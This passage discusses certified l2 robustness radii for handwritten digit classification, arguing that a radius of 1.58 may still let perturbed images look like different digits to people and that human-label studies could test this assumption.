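A radius of 1.58, just under half of 3.24, is safer but does not remove the problem. It rules out a conflict between the labels in the dataset, but a perturbed image outside the dataset can still look like a different digit to people. Turning two black pixels white changes the image by 1.41 in l2 distance, which might be enough to close a narrow gap at the top of a thin 4. Only a study with human labels at this l2 radius could measure how common such cases are.

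Attack results at the same radius have this flaw too, since they count any change of label as a failure, even one that a person would agree with. A certificate at least makes explicit the assumption that the digit stays the same within a given l2 distance. A critic can test this assumption by showing people images from inside the radius. If 1.58 is too large, the certified accuracy at 1.0 can be calculated from the same list of certified radii, without recomputing them.
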